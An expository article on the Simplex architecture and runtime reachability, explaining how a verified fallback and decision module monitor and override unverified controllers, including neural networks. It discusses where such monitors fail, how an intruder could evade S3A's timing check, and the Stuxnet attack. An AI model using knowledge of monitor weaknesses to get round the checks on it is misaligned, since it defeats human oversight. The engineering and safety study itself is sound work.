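# The Simplex architecture and real-time reachability for learned controllers

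## How a Simplex system works and what its guarantee requires

The Simplex architecture lets a machine run safely on software that nobody has proved correct. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a much simpler one whose designers have proved that it keeps the machine safe. Switching logic monitors the machine and gives control to the simple controller before the capable one can do harm. Lui Sha, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the design with colleagues in the 1990s for factories and defence systems. Researchers now apply it to machines controlled by neural networks.

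Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which keeps a system safe during operation by monitoring an untrusted component and overriding it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example in which that component was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet up. Runtime assurance is useful for neural networks because it requires no proof about the network, which is often too complex for one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still puts a Simplex layer at the bottom of its scheme for vehicles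 and drones that rely on large general-purpose networks.

A Simplex system has four parts. The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a car or a pendulum on a cart. The advanced controller, also called the complex controller, is high-performance but unverified. The fallback controller, also called the safety or baseline controller, is a simpler one that can take over. The decision module chooses which controller commands the plant in each control period, the fixed interval between two commands. A system that issues 20 commands a second has a control period of 50 ms.

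### Where the design came from

Sha's original problem was upgrading control software, not learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had improved a process and demonstrated the gain on a pilot plant. The change to the control code was small, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote that code had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production.

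The usual protection, running copies of one program on several computers that vote on the output, does not help here because every copy contains the same design errors. Voting also produces what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails.

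Sha and colleagues instead monitor the plant rather than compare the controllers' outputs. Two controllers can issue different commands and both be acceptable if each meets the stated requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. Sha and colleagues call this analytic redundancy. They divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those with damage or injury) and hazardous states in between, and place a trusted "safety unit" between the new software and the devices it controls. They demonstrated the design by balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a moving cart that falls over without constant correction, and invited audience members to insert arbitrary bugs into the control program while it ran. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. They don't say how many trials they ran, so this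 is only an illustration. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard step in making semiconductors.

By 2001 Sha had moved to the University of Illinois and generalised the idea. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity in software makes a system robust. Splitting a fixed development budget among several versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the versions fit together. According to Foo's seminar slides on the paper, a simple and reliable core that secures the critical functions matters more. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system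 has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sorting is a simple software example of the idea. A program can sort a list with a fast routine of unknown quality, check that the output is in order and contains the right items, and run a slow, proven routine if the check fails. A bad output only delays the correct result. In a moving machine, however, a bad command cannot be undone. If one has pushed a car towards a wall, the fallback must start from wherever the car now is, which is why Sha calls his approach forward recovery. The decision module must therefore check a command before the plant carries it out, and to do so it needs a description of the states from which the fallback can still succeed.

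### Safe, recoverable and invariant

A state is the set of numbers that, together with the commands to come, determines how the plant will move. For a car on a straight road these are its position and its speed. Call a state safe if it breaks no safety constraint at that instant. This is a weak property. Hobbs and colleagues give the case of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour: it has not hit anything, and it is certain to. (They call the collection of such momentarily acceptable states the constraint set, and keep "safe set" for something stronger.)

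A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the system safe indefinitely after taking over in that state. The set of all recoverable states, R, depends on the fallback as well as on the plant. If a car's brakes can decelerate it at 3 m/s² but a cautious fallback applies only half of that, the fallback needs twice the distance to stop, so R excludes many states that a better fallback could keep safe. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest set of states that any permissible controller could keep safe indefinitely. When the constraint is to avoid collisions, the safe states outside that kernel are inevitable collision states, from which every possible control action leads to a crash.

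A set of states is invariant under a controller if the plant, once inside the set, stays there while that controller is running. R is invariant under the fallback because, if the fallback can keep the plant safe forever from one state, it can also do so from every later state on the same path. Conversely, any set of safe states that is invariant under the fallback lies within R. This converse is more useful in practice, because a designer who cannot compute R exactly can look for one such set and treat its states as the recoverable ones.

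### The switching rule and why it works

At the start of each control period, the decision module accepts the advanced controller's command only if every state the command can lead to within that period is recoverable; otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

"Every state that the command can lead to" is a reachable set: all states the system can be in during a stated time, given every allowed start, input and disturbance. There is usually more than one such state even for a single command, because the sensors locate the car only to within some error and the tyres grip more or less well. With x for the current state, u for the proposed command and T for the control period, the test is

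Reach(x, u, [0, T]) ⊆ R.

Computers can seldom calculate a reachable set exactly, so they calculate an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If the over-approximation lies inside R, so does the true reachable set. The test may raise a false alarm when only the extra part extends outside R, but it detects every departure from R that the model allows.

The safety proof uses induction over control periods to show that the state is recoverable at the start of every period and safe throughout it.

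- *Start.* The system begins in a recoverable state. The designer has to ensure this, and no switching logic can repair a failure to do so.
- *Step, command accepted.* Suppose the state is recoverable at the start of some period and the decision module accepts the advanced controller's command. By the rule, every state during the period is recoverable, and hence safe. That includes the last one, with which the next period begins.
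- *Step, command rejected.* Now the fallback drives, from a state that is recoverable by supposition. It keeps the plant safe through the period, and because R is invariant under the fallback, the next period begins in a recoverable state too.

Either way the claim passes from one period to the next, so it holds for as long as the system runs.

This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller arrived at its command. The controller may be a well-tuned program, a partly trained neural network or a program written by a saboteur. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the safety proof gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change that controller. They also caution that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system, but does not replace the need for some initial confidence in the advanced controller.

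### A car and a wall

For example, a car is moving towards a wall at 1.5 m/s. Its brakes decelerate it at 3 m/s², its motor accelerates it at up to 2 m/s², and it receives a new command every 0.05 s. The fallback applies the brakes fully.

A car that brakes at a steady rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop and averages v/2 on the way, so it covers v²/(2b). Here that is 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 m. The car's state is recoverable if the gap to the wall is at least 0.375 m.

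It does not follow that the advanced controller may keep driving down to a gap of 0.375 m. Once the decision module accepts a command, the command runs for a full period before the fallback can act. The worst the advanced controller can do in that time is accelerate at 2 m/s². Over 0.05 s the car then

- covers 1.5 × 0.05 + ½ × 2 × 0.05² = 0.0775 m,
- reaches 1.5 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.6 m/s, and
- from that speed needs 1.6²/(2 × 3) = 0.4267 m to stop.

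The sum is 0.504 m, about a third more than the stopping distance. A decision module that accounts for any possible command must switch to the fallback when the gap is shorter than this sum.

The algebra shows where the extra 0.129 m comes from. With a for the greatest acceleration, the required gap is

v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)(vT + ½aT²).

The second bracket is the distance the car covers in one period at full throttle. The factor in front of the bracket, here 5/3, accounts for the speed the car gains during that period and must later brake away. Doubling the control period to 0.1 s raises the threshold to 0.642 m, so a slower computer requires more distance. The threshold can be lower if the decision module uses the actual command instead of the worst case. If the command is to coast, the car needs only 0.075 + 0.375 = 0.450 m.

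The same example illustrates over-approximation. A crude calculation might use only the fact that the speed stays between 1.5 and 1.6 m/s during the period, and so bound the distance covered by 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.08 m. This raises the threshold from 0.504 to 0.507 m, so the decision module switches at distances between the two even though the car would have been safe. The 3 mm difference hardly matters here, but such slack accumulates over longer predictions and with more variables.

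### What the guarantee assumes

The proof is only as good as its premises, and most of them concern things other than the advanced controller.

The guarantee requires that the fallback behave as its designers proved and that the decision module's code correctly implement the switching rule. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) allows software failures only in the advanced controller and requires engineers to fully verify everything else. This is less work than verifying a neural network, but a bug in the decision module would still invalidate the guarantee.

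The physical model must be right as well. Suppose the wall example assumes brakes of 3 m/s² and worn pads deliver 2.5. The car accepts full throttle at a gap of 0.504 m, as the rule permits, then brakes one period later and hits the wall at about 0.65 m/s, even though every component has worked to specification. Wang and colleagues designed RSimplex for such failures. In their example, a damaged wheel on a pendulum cart raises the friction, so the plant no longer moves as the model predicts, and the states certified as recoverable may no longer be so. RSimplex adds a second trigger, a monitor that estimates how far the plant departs from its model and forces a switch when the estimate passes a threshold. It also uses a fallback designed to tolerate a bounded departure. It still assumes that no sensor or actuator fails. The more general remedy, which Hobbs and colleagues also describe, is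 to include the uncertainty in the model. If the designer allows for any braking rate from 2.5 to 3 m/s², the proof covers the worn pads, and the threshold gap rises to 0.59 m.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the system measures the state. If the sensor measures the gap as 5 cm longer than it is, the decision module accepts a command it should have rejected, and the car hits the wall at about 0.55 m/s. The solution is again to use a bound. The module treats the measurement as a range of possible states and accepts a command only if every state in the range passes the test.

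Finally, everything must happen on time. If the switch comes one period late while the advanced controller is still accelerating, the impact speed is about 0.9 m/s, the worst of these three failures. A faulty advanced controller can cause such a delay without issuing any bad command, by taking processor time that the decision module needs. To prevent this, Sha and colleagues in 1995 ran each subsystem in its own region of memory and proposed either counting the processor time that the untrusted software uses or giving the safety unit a higher priority so that it always runs first. They relied on rate-monotonic scheduling, a theory that gives tasks with shorter periods higher priority and guarantees every deadline if total processor load stays under a known limit. For their version with three computers that monitor one another, they proved that a misbehaving leader loses control within twice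 the longest sampling period after the fault becomes detectable. A designer has to include such a delay in the margin, as with the car's 0.05 s.

### Finding the recoverable states

For a car and a wall, a formula from school physics gives R. Most plants have more variables and no such formula, so designers long relied on two methods that do the difficult computation before the machine runs.

One comes from control theory and uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, something like an energy, that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls along every path the plant takes under the fallback. Because the number only falls, the plant can never leave a region where the number is below some level. Each such region, called a level set, is invariant, and if it contains only safe states, it lies inside R. It also lies inside the fallback's region of attraction,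 the set of states from which the plant eventually settles at rest. Being in the region of attraction is not enough on its own, because a plant can violate a constraint before it settles.

For a plant with linear equations, ẋ = Ax + Bu, and a fallback of the form u = Kx, the standard choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, whose level sets are ellipsoids. V falls along every path exactly when the matrix (A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) is negative definite. This condition multiplies the unknowns K and P together, which makes it awkward to solve, but substituting Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ turns it into

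AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0,

where ≺ 0 means "is negative definite". The unknowns now appear only linearly, hence the name linear matrix inequality, and standard software solves such problems efficiently. A safety constraint aᵀx ≤ 1 holds throughout the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 exactly when aᵀQa ≤ 1, which is linear in Q too. The solver then searches for the Q that meets all the conditions and gives the ellipsoid the greatest volume. Danbing Seto and Sha worked this out for the inverted pendulum in 1999. As the slides *Verified Switched Control System Design* (2014) lay the method out, the engineer supplies A, B and the constraints and gets back both a fallback K and a matrix P. At runtime the check on a state is one line of arithmetic: is xᵀPx less than 1?

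An elliptical region leaves out some recoverable states. Suppose a car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in either direction and its fallback parks it 1 m short of a wall. Let p be its distance beyond the parking point and v its speed, both positive towards the wall, and let the fallback command the acceleration −2.5p − v. The function V = 2.5p² + v² then changes at the rate −2v², so it never rises, which makes the region V ≤ 2.5 invariant. Within that region the car never passes p = 1, where the wall stands, and the commands stay within 3 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, the car must be at least 0.684 m from the wall to be in the region, but the same fallback can start at that speed 0.4 m from the wall and still stop about 2 cm short of it. A car standing still 2.5 m from the wall is also outside the region, so the decision module would not count it as recoverable. A solver would find a better ellipse than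 this one, which was chosen for easy arithmetic, but no ellipse fits the true outline of R.

Nonlinear plants are harder to analyze because a linear model is accurate only near the equilibrium. Enayati Kafshgarkolaei and Hemati (2025), in *Local Stability and Stabilization*, extend the approach to plants whose equations contain squares and products of the variables. They still obtain ellipsoidal inner estimates of the region of attraction.

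The other method is offline reachability. The designer divides the state space into small boxes and, for each box, computes an over-approximation of the states the plant can reach from it under the fallback. If that set avoids all unsafe states and ends inside a region already known to be recoverable, every state in the box is recoverable, and the decision module can look up the result later. With this method, R does not have to be an ellipsoid. The method also works for hybrid systems, in which smooth motion alternates with abrupt changes of mode.

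Its errors come from grouping states into boxes. Suppose one box holds all states of the wall-bound car with a gap between 0.35 and 0.40 m and a speed between 1.4 and 1.5 m/s. In the worst corner, the car needs 0.375 m to stop but has only 0.35 m, so the whole box is rejected. That includes a car moving at 1.4 m/s with a 0.40 m gap, which needs only 0.327 m. Smaller boxes reject fewer safe states, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 divisions per variable, the car needs 10,000 boxes, and a pendulum on a cart, which has four variables, needs 100 million. The designer must also know the constraints in advance, which is reasonable for a pendulum on a fixed track but much less reasonable for a car that meets unmapped obstacles.

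### The second measure of a design

A decision module that rejects every command satisfies the safety proof, even though the advanced controller then does nothing. Only the "command rejected" step ever applies, so the fallback is always in control and the plant stays in R. The car would brake to a stop and never move again. Sha's factory would run the old program forever and never use the improved process.

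A design therefore needs a second measure, conservatism, which is how often the system overrides the advanced controller when that controller would have been safe. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) requires both that the decision module never let the system enter an unsafe state and that it otherwise use the advanced controller as much as possible. The first requirement takes priority, so a designer may never give up safety for performance.

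A Simplex system becomes more conservative wherever a calculation leaves room for error, such as when an ellipsoid covers only part of R, a box fails because of one corner, or the assumed braking rate is lower than the real one. A weak fallback also makes the system more conservative, since a smaller R forces an earlier switch. None of these invalidates the proof, but together they can leave the advanced controller in control very little of the time. Much of the later work on Simplex tries to increase that time, mainly by computing reachable sets in milliseconds while the machine runs, only for its current state.

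## Stanley Bak's early systems: a fallback in hardware and an off-road vehicle

Early Simplex designs ran the advanced controller, the fallback controller and the decision module as ordinary programs on top of an operating system. The switching rule could therefore protect the plant from bad commands only while the operating system kept those programs running. If the operating system crashed, the fallback stopped too. The separate memory regions and task priorities in Sha and colleagues' 1995 design do not prevent this, because the operating system enforces them.

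Stanley Bak began working on the problem as a graduate student at Illinois, with Sha and with Marco Caccamo, who later supervised his doctorate. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out that even a formally verified fallback program can't help if the software or hardware it runs on fails. The failure could be in the real-time operating system (one designed to finish tasks by fixed deadlines), the middleware that passes data between programs, or the microprocessor.

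### A fallback with its own hardware

Their design, System-Level Simplex, leaves the advanced controller on the microprocessor and moves the fallback and the decision module to a separate chip. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) identifies the chip as a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular job. If the microprocessor freezes, the decision module stops receiving its commands and gives control to the fallback.

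Such a system is fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault instead of shutting down. An inverted pendulum needs this because it falls over once control stops, and a pacemaker needs it because a patient's life can depend on it. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* notes that a fail-operational system may lose some functions and still be safe, and gives System-Level Simplex as an example. After a fault, only the simpler controller runs the plant, which may perform worse but stays safe.

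The circuits still have to be correct. Bak and colleagues automated part of the work of ensuring this, using tools that build and check a description of the system in AADL, a language for specifying components and their connections. The tools then generate code in VHDL, a language for specifying digital circuits.

Bak and colleagues tested the pendulum by putting bugs into the control program, as Sha's audiences had done, and by making the operating system fail. They report that the design withstood both kinds of fault. Injection tests cover only the faults that the testers think of, so the argument for all the others rests on the separation between the two chips. That separation does not protect against faults in parts the chips share. If both read the same faulty angle sensor, for instance, the decision module will judge the wrong state.

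Bak and colleagues compared the safety guarantees of their pacemaker design with those of a previous-generation device. The comparison shows which failures each design rules out in principle, but it doesn't measure how often either fails.

### The off-road vehicle

Bak's master's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), next applied the design to an industrial machine, in a case study with John Deere, the maker of farm machinery. He concentrated on the decision module. He used model checking, in which a program explores every state a model can enter and reports any path to a forbidden one, to help create the switching logic and to verify it. This produced verified VHDL, circuit code ready to configure a chip. A tool generated the code, so no engineer had to translate the logic by hand and risk adding an error.

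A vehicle is hard to model-check because its position and speed vary continuously, giving it infinitely many states. In *Hybrid Cyberphysical System Verification with Simplex Using Discrete Abstractions*, Bak, Greer and Mitra (2010) addressed this by combining Simplex with discrete abstraction. A discrete abstraction groups the states into finitely many regions and draws an arrow from one region to another if the plant can move from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from the starting region to an unsafe one, the real plant cannot reach an unsafe region, however long it runs. A chain that does reach an unsafe region may be a false alarm, because the plant might enter a region at a state from which it cannot follow the next arrow. The designer can then split that region and check again.

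A designer needs reachable sets to draw the arrows, and because an off-road vehicle is a hybrid system, these sets must cover its changes of mode. For example, a hypothetical vehicle is driving towards a ditch at 5 m/s when its fallback commands the brakes. The hydraulics need 0.3 s to build up pressure, and the vehicle continues at constant speed during that time. It then decelerates at between 2 and 4 m/s², depending on the ground.

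In the first mode, the vehicle covers 1.5 m. In the second, it covers between 3.125 m on firm ground and 6.25 m on loose ground. The reachable set of stopping points therefore runs from 4.625 to 7.75 m ahead, and the state is recoverable only if the ditch is at least 7.75 m away. For any speed v, the same calculation gives the boundary 0.3v + v²/4.

If the brakes already have full pressure when the fallback takes over, the system skips the first mode and the boundary is v²/4, or 6.25 m at 5 m/s. The mode is therefore part of the state, and the decision module needs a separate boundary for each mode. The designer computes both boundaries before the vehicle moves. At runtime the module only looks up the boundary for the current mode and adds a margin for what the advanced controller can do in one control period.

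Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues (2011) call the approach sandboxing in *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems*. A sandbox usually limits which files and memory a suspect program can touch, but here it limits what the program can do to a physical machine. They give practical reasons for sandboxing the controller rather than verifying it. A company may have outsourced the software or written it without a formal model, and even an existing model may be too large to analyse. These obstacles don't affect the calculation for the ditch, which uses only the vehicle's motion and the behaviour of its brakes.

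The calculation does need firm limits on that motion, such as the 2 m/s² the vehicle achieves on the worst ground. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, later extended sandboxing to plants that move partly at random. The untrusted controllers they have in mind include deep neural networks.

### Fleets, and a monitor that must be on time

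Bak's dissertation, *Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems* (2013), moved from single machines to groups of them, such as fleets of autonomous farm vehicles. (COTS stands for commercial off-the-shelf, meaning cheap standard components.) Even if each vehicle is controlled perfectly, two can collide if the software that coordinates them sends both to the same place.

Bak's solution has two layers. The top layer is a filter that blocks some of the coordinating software's commands before they reach the vehicles. Suppose two tractors must never be on the same strip of a field. The filter can hold back the command that sends the second tractor onto the strip until the first has left. This works only if each tractor stays where its commands put it, and a bug in a tractor's steering program could make it stray. The lower layer therefore gives each tractor its own Simplex system, which keeps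 the tractor within the limits the filter assumes. Together, the two layers guarantee the fleet's safety even if neither the coordinating software nor the steering programs have been proven correct.

The other half of the dissertation is about cost, especially timing on cheap hardware. An F-16 is aerodynamically unstable, so its control system must make adjustments dozens of times a second without fail. Most off-the-shelf computers cannot guarantee this, and the custom-made computers that can are very expensive.

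The main source of interference is shared memory. A program may have a processor core to itself and still have to wait while another core or a peripheral device uses the memory. According to the summary of a related research project in the grants database Grantome, a device that has locked the shared bus can delay the processor regardless of the scheduler's guarantees. The project's remedy was a "smart bridge", an FPGA placed between a group of peripherals and the rest of the computer to protect it from their misbehaviour. Bak's dissertation provides methods for limiting interference from both peripherals and other cores.

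A safety monitor's switching threshold has to allow for such delays, as with the car and the wall. For the vehicle near the ditch, a delay of up to a tenth of a second adds half a metre to the threshold. A threshold can be safe only if the delay has an upper limit.

### Intruders and crashes

Bak and his colleagues then applied the same timing discipline to security. The Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A), designed by Mohan and colleagues in 2012, responded to Stuxnet, a computer worm that infected industrial controllers. Stuxnet drove motors that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 Hz at 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, while showing the operators normal readings. A Simplex system treats an infected controller like any other untrusted controller, so the fallback on the FPGA still protects the plant. But a decision module that monitors only the plant cannot detect the infection until the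 plant starts to behave abnormally.

S3A therefore also monitors the computer's execution time. Control programs tend to be simple, with no loops of unknown length and no memory allocated on the fly, so they take almost the same time on every run. An intruder's code takes extra time, and the FPGA switches to the fallback when it detects the difference. On an inverted pendulum, Mohan and colleagues report detecting changes in execution time as small as 0.6 µs, although their abstract instead describes this figure as the time needed to detect an intrusion. An attacker who imitates the normal timing can evade this check, but S3A still checks the state of the plant. The design assumes that nobody can tamper with the FPGA and that engineers update the controller rarely and never remotely.

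A second chip adds cost, and Caccamo's group also looked for a way to survive operating-system crashes with one processor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) relies on the ability of many embedded computers to restart very quickly. When a critical task fails to finish on time, the whole system restarts, loads a clean copy of its software from read-only memory and runs the interrupted tasks again. If it does this before the tasks' deadlines, the failure does not affect the plant.

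A watchdog timer, which is a hardware clock, restarts the computer unless a monitoring task acknowledges it in time. The monitoring task does so only if the critical task has recorded its completion. If the operating system crashes, the monitoring task cannot run, so the watchdog expires and restarts the computer. The order of work within a control period also protects against crashes. The fallback runs first and places its command in the output buffer, and the advanced controller runs next. The decision module runs last and replaces the fallback's command only if the advanced controller's command is safe. A crash partway through therefore leaves a safe command in the buffer.

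The hard part is fitting the repeated work into the schedule. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three tasks that need 1 unit of processor time in every 3, 2 in every 8 and 4 in every 22. These occupy about 77 per cent of the processor, and without a restart the longest task finishes at time 12. If the system restarts just before time 10, and the restart takes no time, the longest task loses the 3 units of work it had done and must begin again, while the shorter tasks keep interrupting it. At its deadline, time 22, it is still one unit short. Abdi and colleagues spend much of the paper deriving conditions under which critical tasks avoid missing their deadlines in this way, and they compare scheduling methods in a simulator.

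Abdi and colleagues assume that a fault can stop the fallback and the decision module from producing output but cannot make them produce wrong output. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a corrupted operating system that silently changes a braking command. They also require a minimum interval between faults, since a computer that restarts constantly would never finish its work.

### Neural networks on a shared chip

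Neural networks make the problem that System-Level Simplex addressed in 2009 worse. They usually run on large general-purpose software, such as Linux and a deep-learning framework, which isn't designed to guarantee deadlines and gives attackers many ways in. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put such a network and its fallback on the same chip but in separate virtual machines, software environments that each behave like a separate computer. A hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, divides processor cores, memory and devices between them. The network runs in the "rich domain", while the fallback, the decision module and the connection to the motors are in the "safe domain". Unlike in System-Level Simplex, the two sides share a chip, so the guarantee depends on the hypervisor.

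One of the two test cases was a small wheeled rover that had to drive a 20-metre corridor course with two bends. Its neural network chose speed and turning rate from three laser-measured distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. The decision module used the same distances to define three safety zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. It stopped the rover in the inner zone until a person allowed the network to resume. Nesti and colleagues set these values by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. The rover's safety therefore rests on trials rather than on a proof about its motion.

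They first commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones slowed it to a stop without a collision. Next they threw a cardboard box in front of it during a normal run. The decision module triggered a stop within one 100 ms control period, during which a rover moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm. The hypervisor added little delay, as more than 99 per cent of 10,000 round-trip messages between the domains took 10 µs or less.

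The argument for the side zones is less convincing. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because the corridor was about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They argue that small zones are enough because the network cannot command more than 1 m/s. But the rover's safety then depends on a property of the advanced controller, and a Simplex design is supposed to avoid such dependence.

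Their simulated attack removed this property by doubling the network's output, which allowed commands of up to 2 m/s. The rover weaved along the corridor, probably because the network had never driven so fast, and the decision module repeatedly limited its speed. The rover reached the end without a collision or a safety stop. This is a good result for a single run, but the attacker used a channel the researchers had built for the purpose and did not try to break through the hypervisor. The rover's safe domain also ran a stripped-down version of Linux without internet access, so a crash there would disable the fallback, as in the designs that Bak set out to replace.

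The other test case, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, was closer to the classic design. Its safe domain ran a small real-time operating system on one processor core. Its decision module used the ellipsoid test described earlier and switched to the fallback when xᵀPx reached 1. To avoid rapid switching, the module returned control to the network only once the value fell below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

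The decision module ran every 2 ms and needed less than 0.4 µs to compute xᵀPx. The neural network's timing was far less predictable. Over 10,000 samples, the complete exchange with the rich domain took between 289 and 3,976 µs, and the longest came within 24 µs of the 4 ms control period. A slower exchange could well occur, since the longest observed time is not a proven maximum. A late command would not endanger the pendulum, because the decision module also checks whether a fresh command has arrived and can switch to the fallback if none has. However, S3A's timing check would be hard to apply to a controller whose normal running time varies almost fourteenfold.

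The switching rule is the weak point because the decision module tests only the pendulum's current state, whereas the classic rule tests the states that the next command could lead to. One bad command could therefore carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction. They left it out because computing time was limited and because the ellipsoid covers only a small part of the states that the fallback can handle, which leaves some room for error. They checked the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state from which the fallback failed to recover. In their experiments on the real pendulum, no single command took it from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state.

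## Deciding online when to switch: the inverted pendulum

Nesti and colleagues left prediction out of their pendulum's decision module partly because computing time was limited. Bak, Taylor Johnson, Caccamo and Sha had worked on this problem a decade earlier in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2014), and a longer version followed in 2016. The decision module in their design computes a reachable set from the pendulum's current state while the pendulum is moving. This lets it accept many commands that an ellipsoid test would reject, and the proof of safety still holds.

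### Where the ellipsoid falls short

The design starts from the linear fallback u = Kx and the invariant ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 that Seto and Sha's offline method produces. According to *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014), the ellipsoid leaves out recoverable states because it rules out saturation and because its shape is fixed.

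When a controller commands more than a motor can deliver, the motor saturates and runs at its maximum. The formula u = Kx then no longer describes the motor's output, so the linear analysis behind the ellipsoid no longer applies. The offline method avoids this by requiring the fallback's commands to stay within the motor's limit everywhere in the ellipsoid. But a saturated motor still pushes, and it would bring the pendulum back from many of the states this constraint excludes.

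The state of a simplified pendulum is a single number x, which combines how far the rod leans and how fast it is tipping. With the motor off, x grows at a rate equal to x. The motor can change that rate by at most 1 in either direction, so dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1. Let the fallback be u = −2x.

Up to x = 0.5, the motor can deliver the input the fallback computes, and x shrinks. Between 0.5 and 1, the motor is saturated, but x still shrinks because its rate of change, x − 1, is negative. From 1 upwards, the motor is too weak to reduce x. The recoverable states therefore extend almost to 1 on either side, while the linear analysis covers only those up to 0.5. A gentler fallback, u = −1.25x, would not saturate the motor until x = 0.8, but it would bring the rod back more slowly.

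The loss from using a fixed shape grows with the number of variables. A ball that just fits inside a box fills 79 per cent of it in two dimensions, 31 per cent in four and 0.25 per cent in ten. A pendulum on a cart has four variables, so if its recoverable states formed a box, the largest ellipsoid inside it would miss more than two thirds of them.

The designer also has to leave a buffer inside the ellipsoid's edge to allow for the worst possible command, as with the car and the wall. With a control period of 0.05 s and the motor pushing the wrong way at full strength, the simplified pendulum can go from 0.427 to 0.5 in one period, so the decision module must switch at 0.427.

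One alternative is to map the recoverable states more exactly before deployment, for instance by simulating the fallback from every point of a grid. For a plant with 11 variables and 100 divisions of each, Bak and colleagues calculate that this would take 317 million years at one microsecond per simulation. A year of computing would allow only about 17 divisions per variable, or roughly one point every 20 degrees for an angle. The simulations would also not prove that the states between the points are recoverable.

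Offline reachability covers the states in between, but the decision module then has to store the results. In an example from Bak and colleagues, Flow*, a reachability tool for nonlinear systems, produced about 3 MB of output for ten short time steps of a nine-variable biological model. Many small microcontrollers have only a few kilobytes of memory.

### A core region and a way back to it

Bak and colleagues keep the ellipsoid but use it as a core region. The advanced controller may take the plant outside the core as long as the plant violates no constraint there and the fallback is certain to bring it back.

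Let E be the core region, S the set of safe states, T the control period and τ the look-ahead horizon, which is how far into the future the module computes. Engineers prove before deployment that E contains only safe states and is invariant under the fallback. At runtime, given the current state x and a proposed command u, the decision module accepts the command if three conditions hold:

1. If the plant follows the command u for one control period, every state it can reach lies in S.
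2. If the fallback then takes over, every state the plant can reach within τ lies in S.
3. At the end of τ, every state the plant can be in lies in E.

With X for the set of states in which the control period can end, the conditions are

Reach(x, u, [0, T]) ⊆ S,
Reach(X, fallback, [0, τ]) ⊆ S,
Reach(X, fallback, τ) ⊆ E.

The module thus simulates the advanced controller's command for only one period, and the rest of the prediction covers the fallback, whose behaviour engineers know. The core region lets the module stop the prediction at τ, because the offline proof covers everything after that. Without this region, the module would have to follow the fallback indefinitely to show that the plant stays safe.

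The safety argument is again an induction over control periods. A state is certified if the fallback, starting there, keeps the plant safe and brings it into E within τ. The system starts in E, so its first state is certified. If the module accepts a command, condition 1 makes the coming period safe, and conditions 2 and 3 make the state at its end certified. If the module rejects the command, the fallback takes over from a certified state and the plant follows a path the module has already proved safe, so the next state is certified too.

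A rejection therefore needs no new calculation. If the module can't finish its computation in time, or the result is inconclusive, the fallback can still take over safely because of the previous period's proof, although performance is reduced.

The rule is also slightly more permissive than the general Simplex rule, which requires every state during the period to be recoverable. Here the states within the period only have to be safe, because the fallback can't take over until the period ends.

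On the simplified pendulum, E is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose x = 0.7, the look-ahead horizon is 1 s, and the advanced controller commands a full push in the wrong direction. After one period x is 0.787. The saturated fallback then needs 0.85 s to bring it back to 0.5, so the module accepts the command. At x = 0.75 it would reject the same push but accept a command that leaves the motor idle. An ellipsoid with a buffer would reject both.

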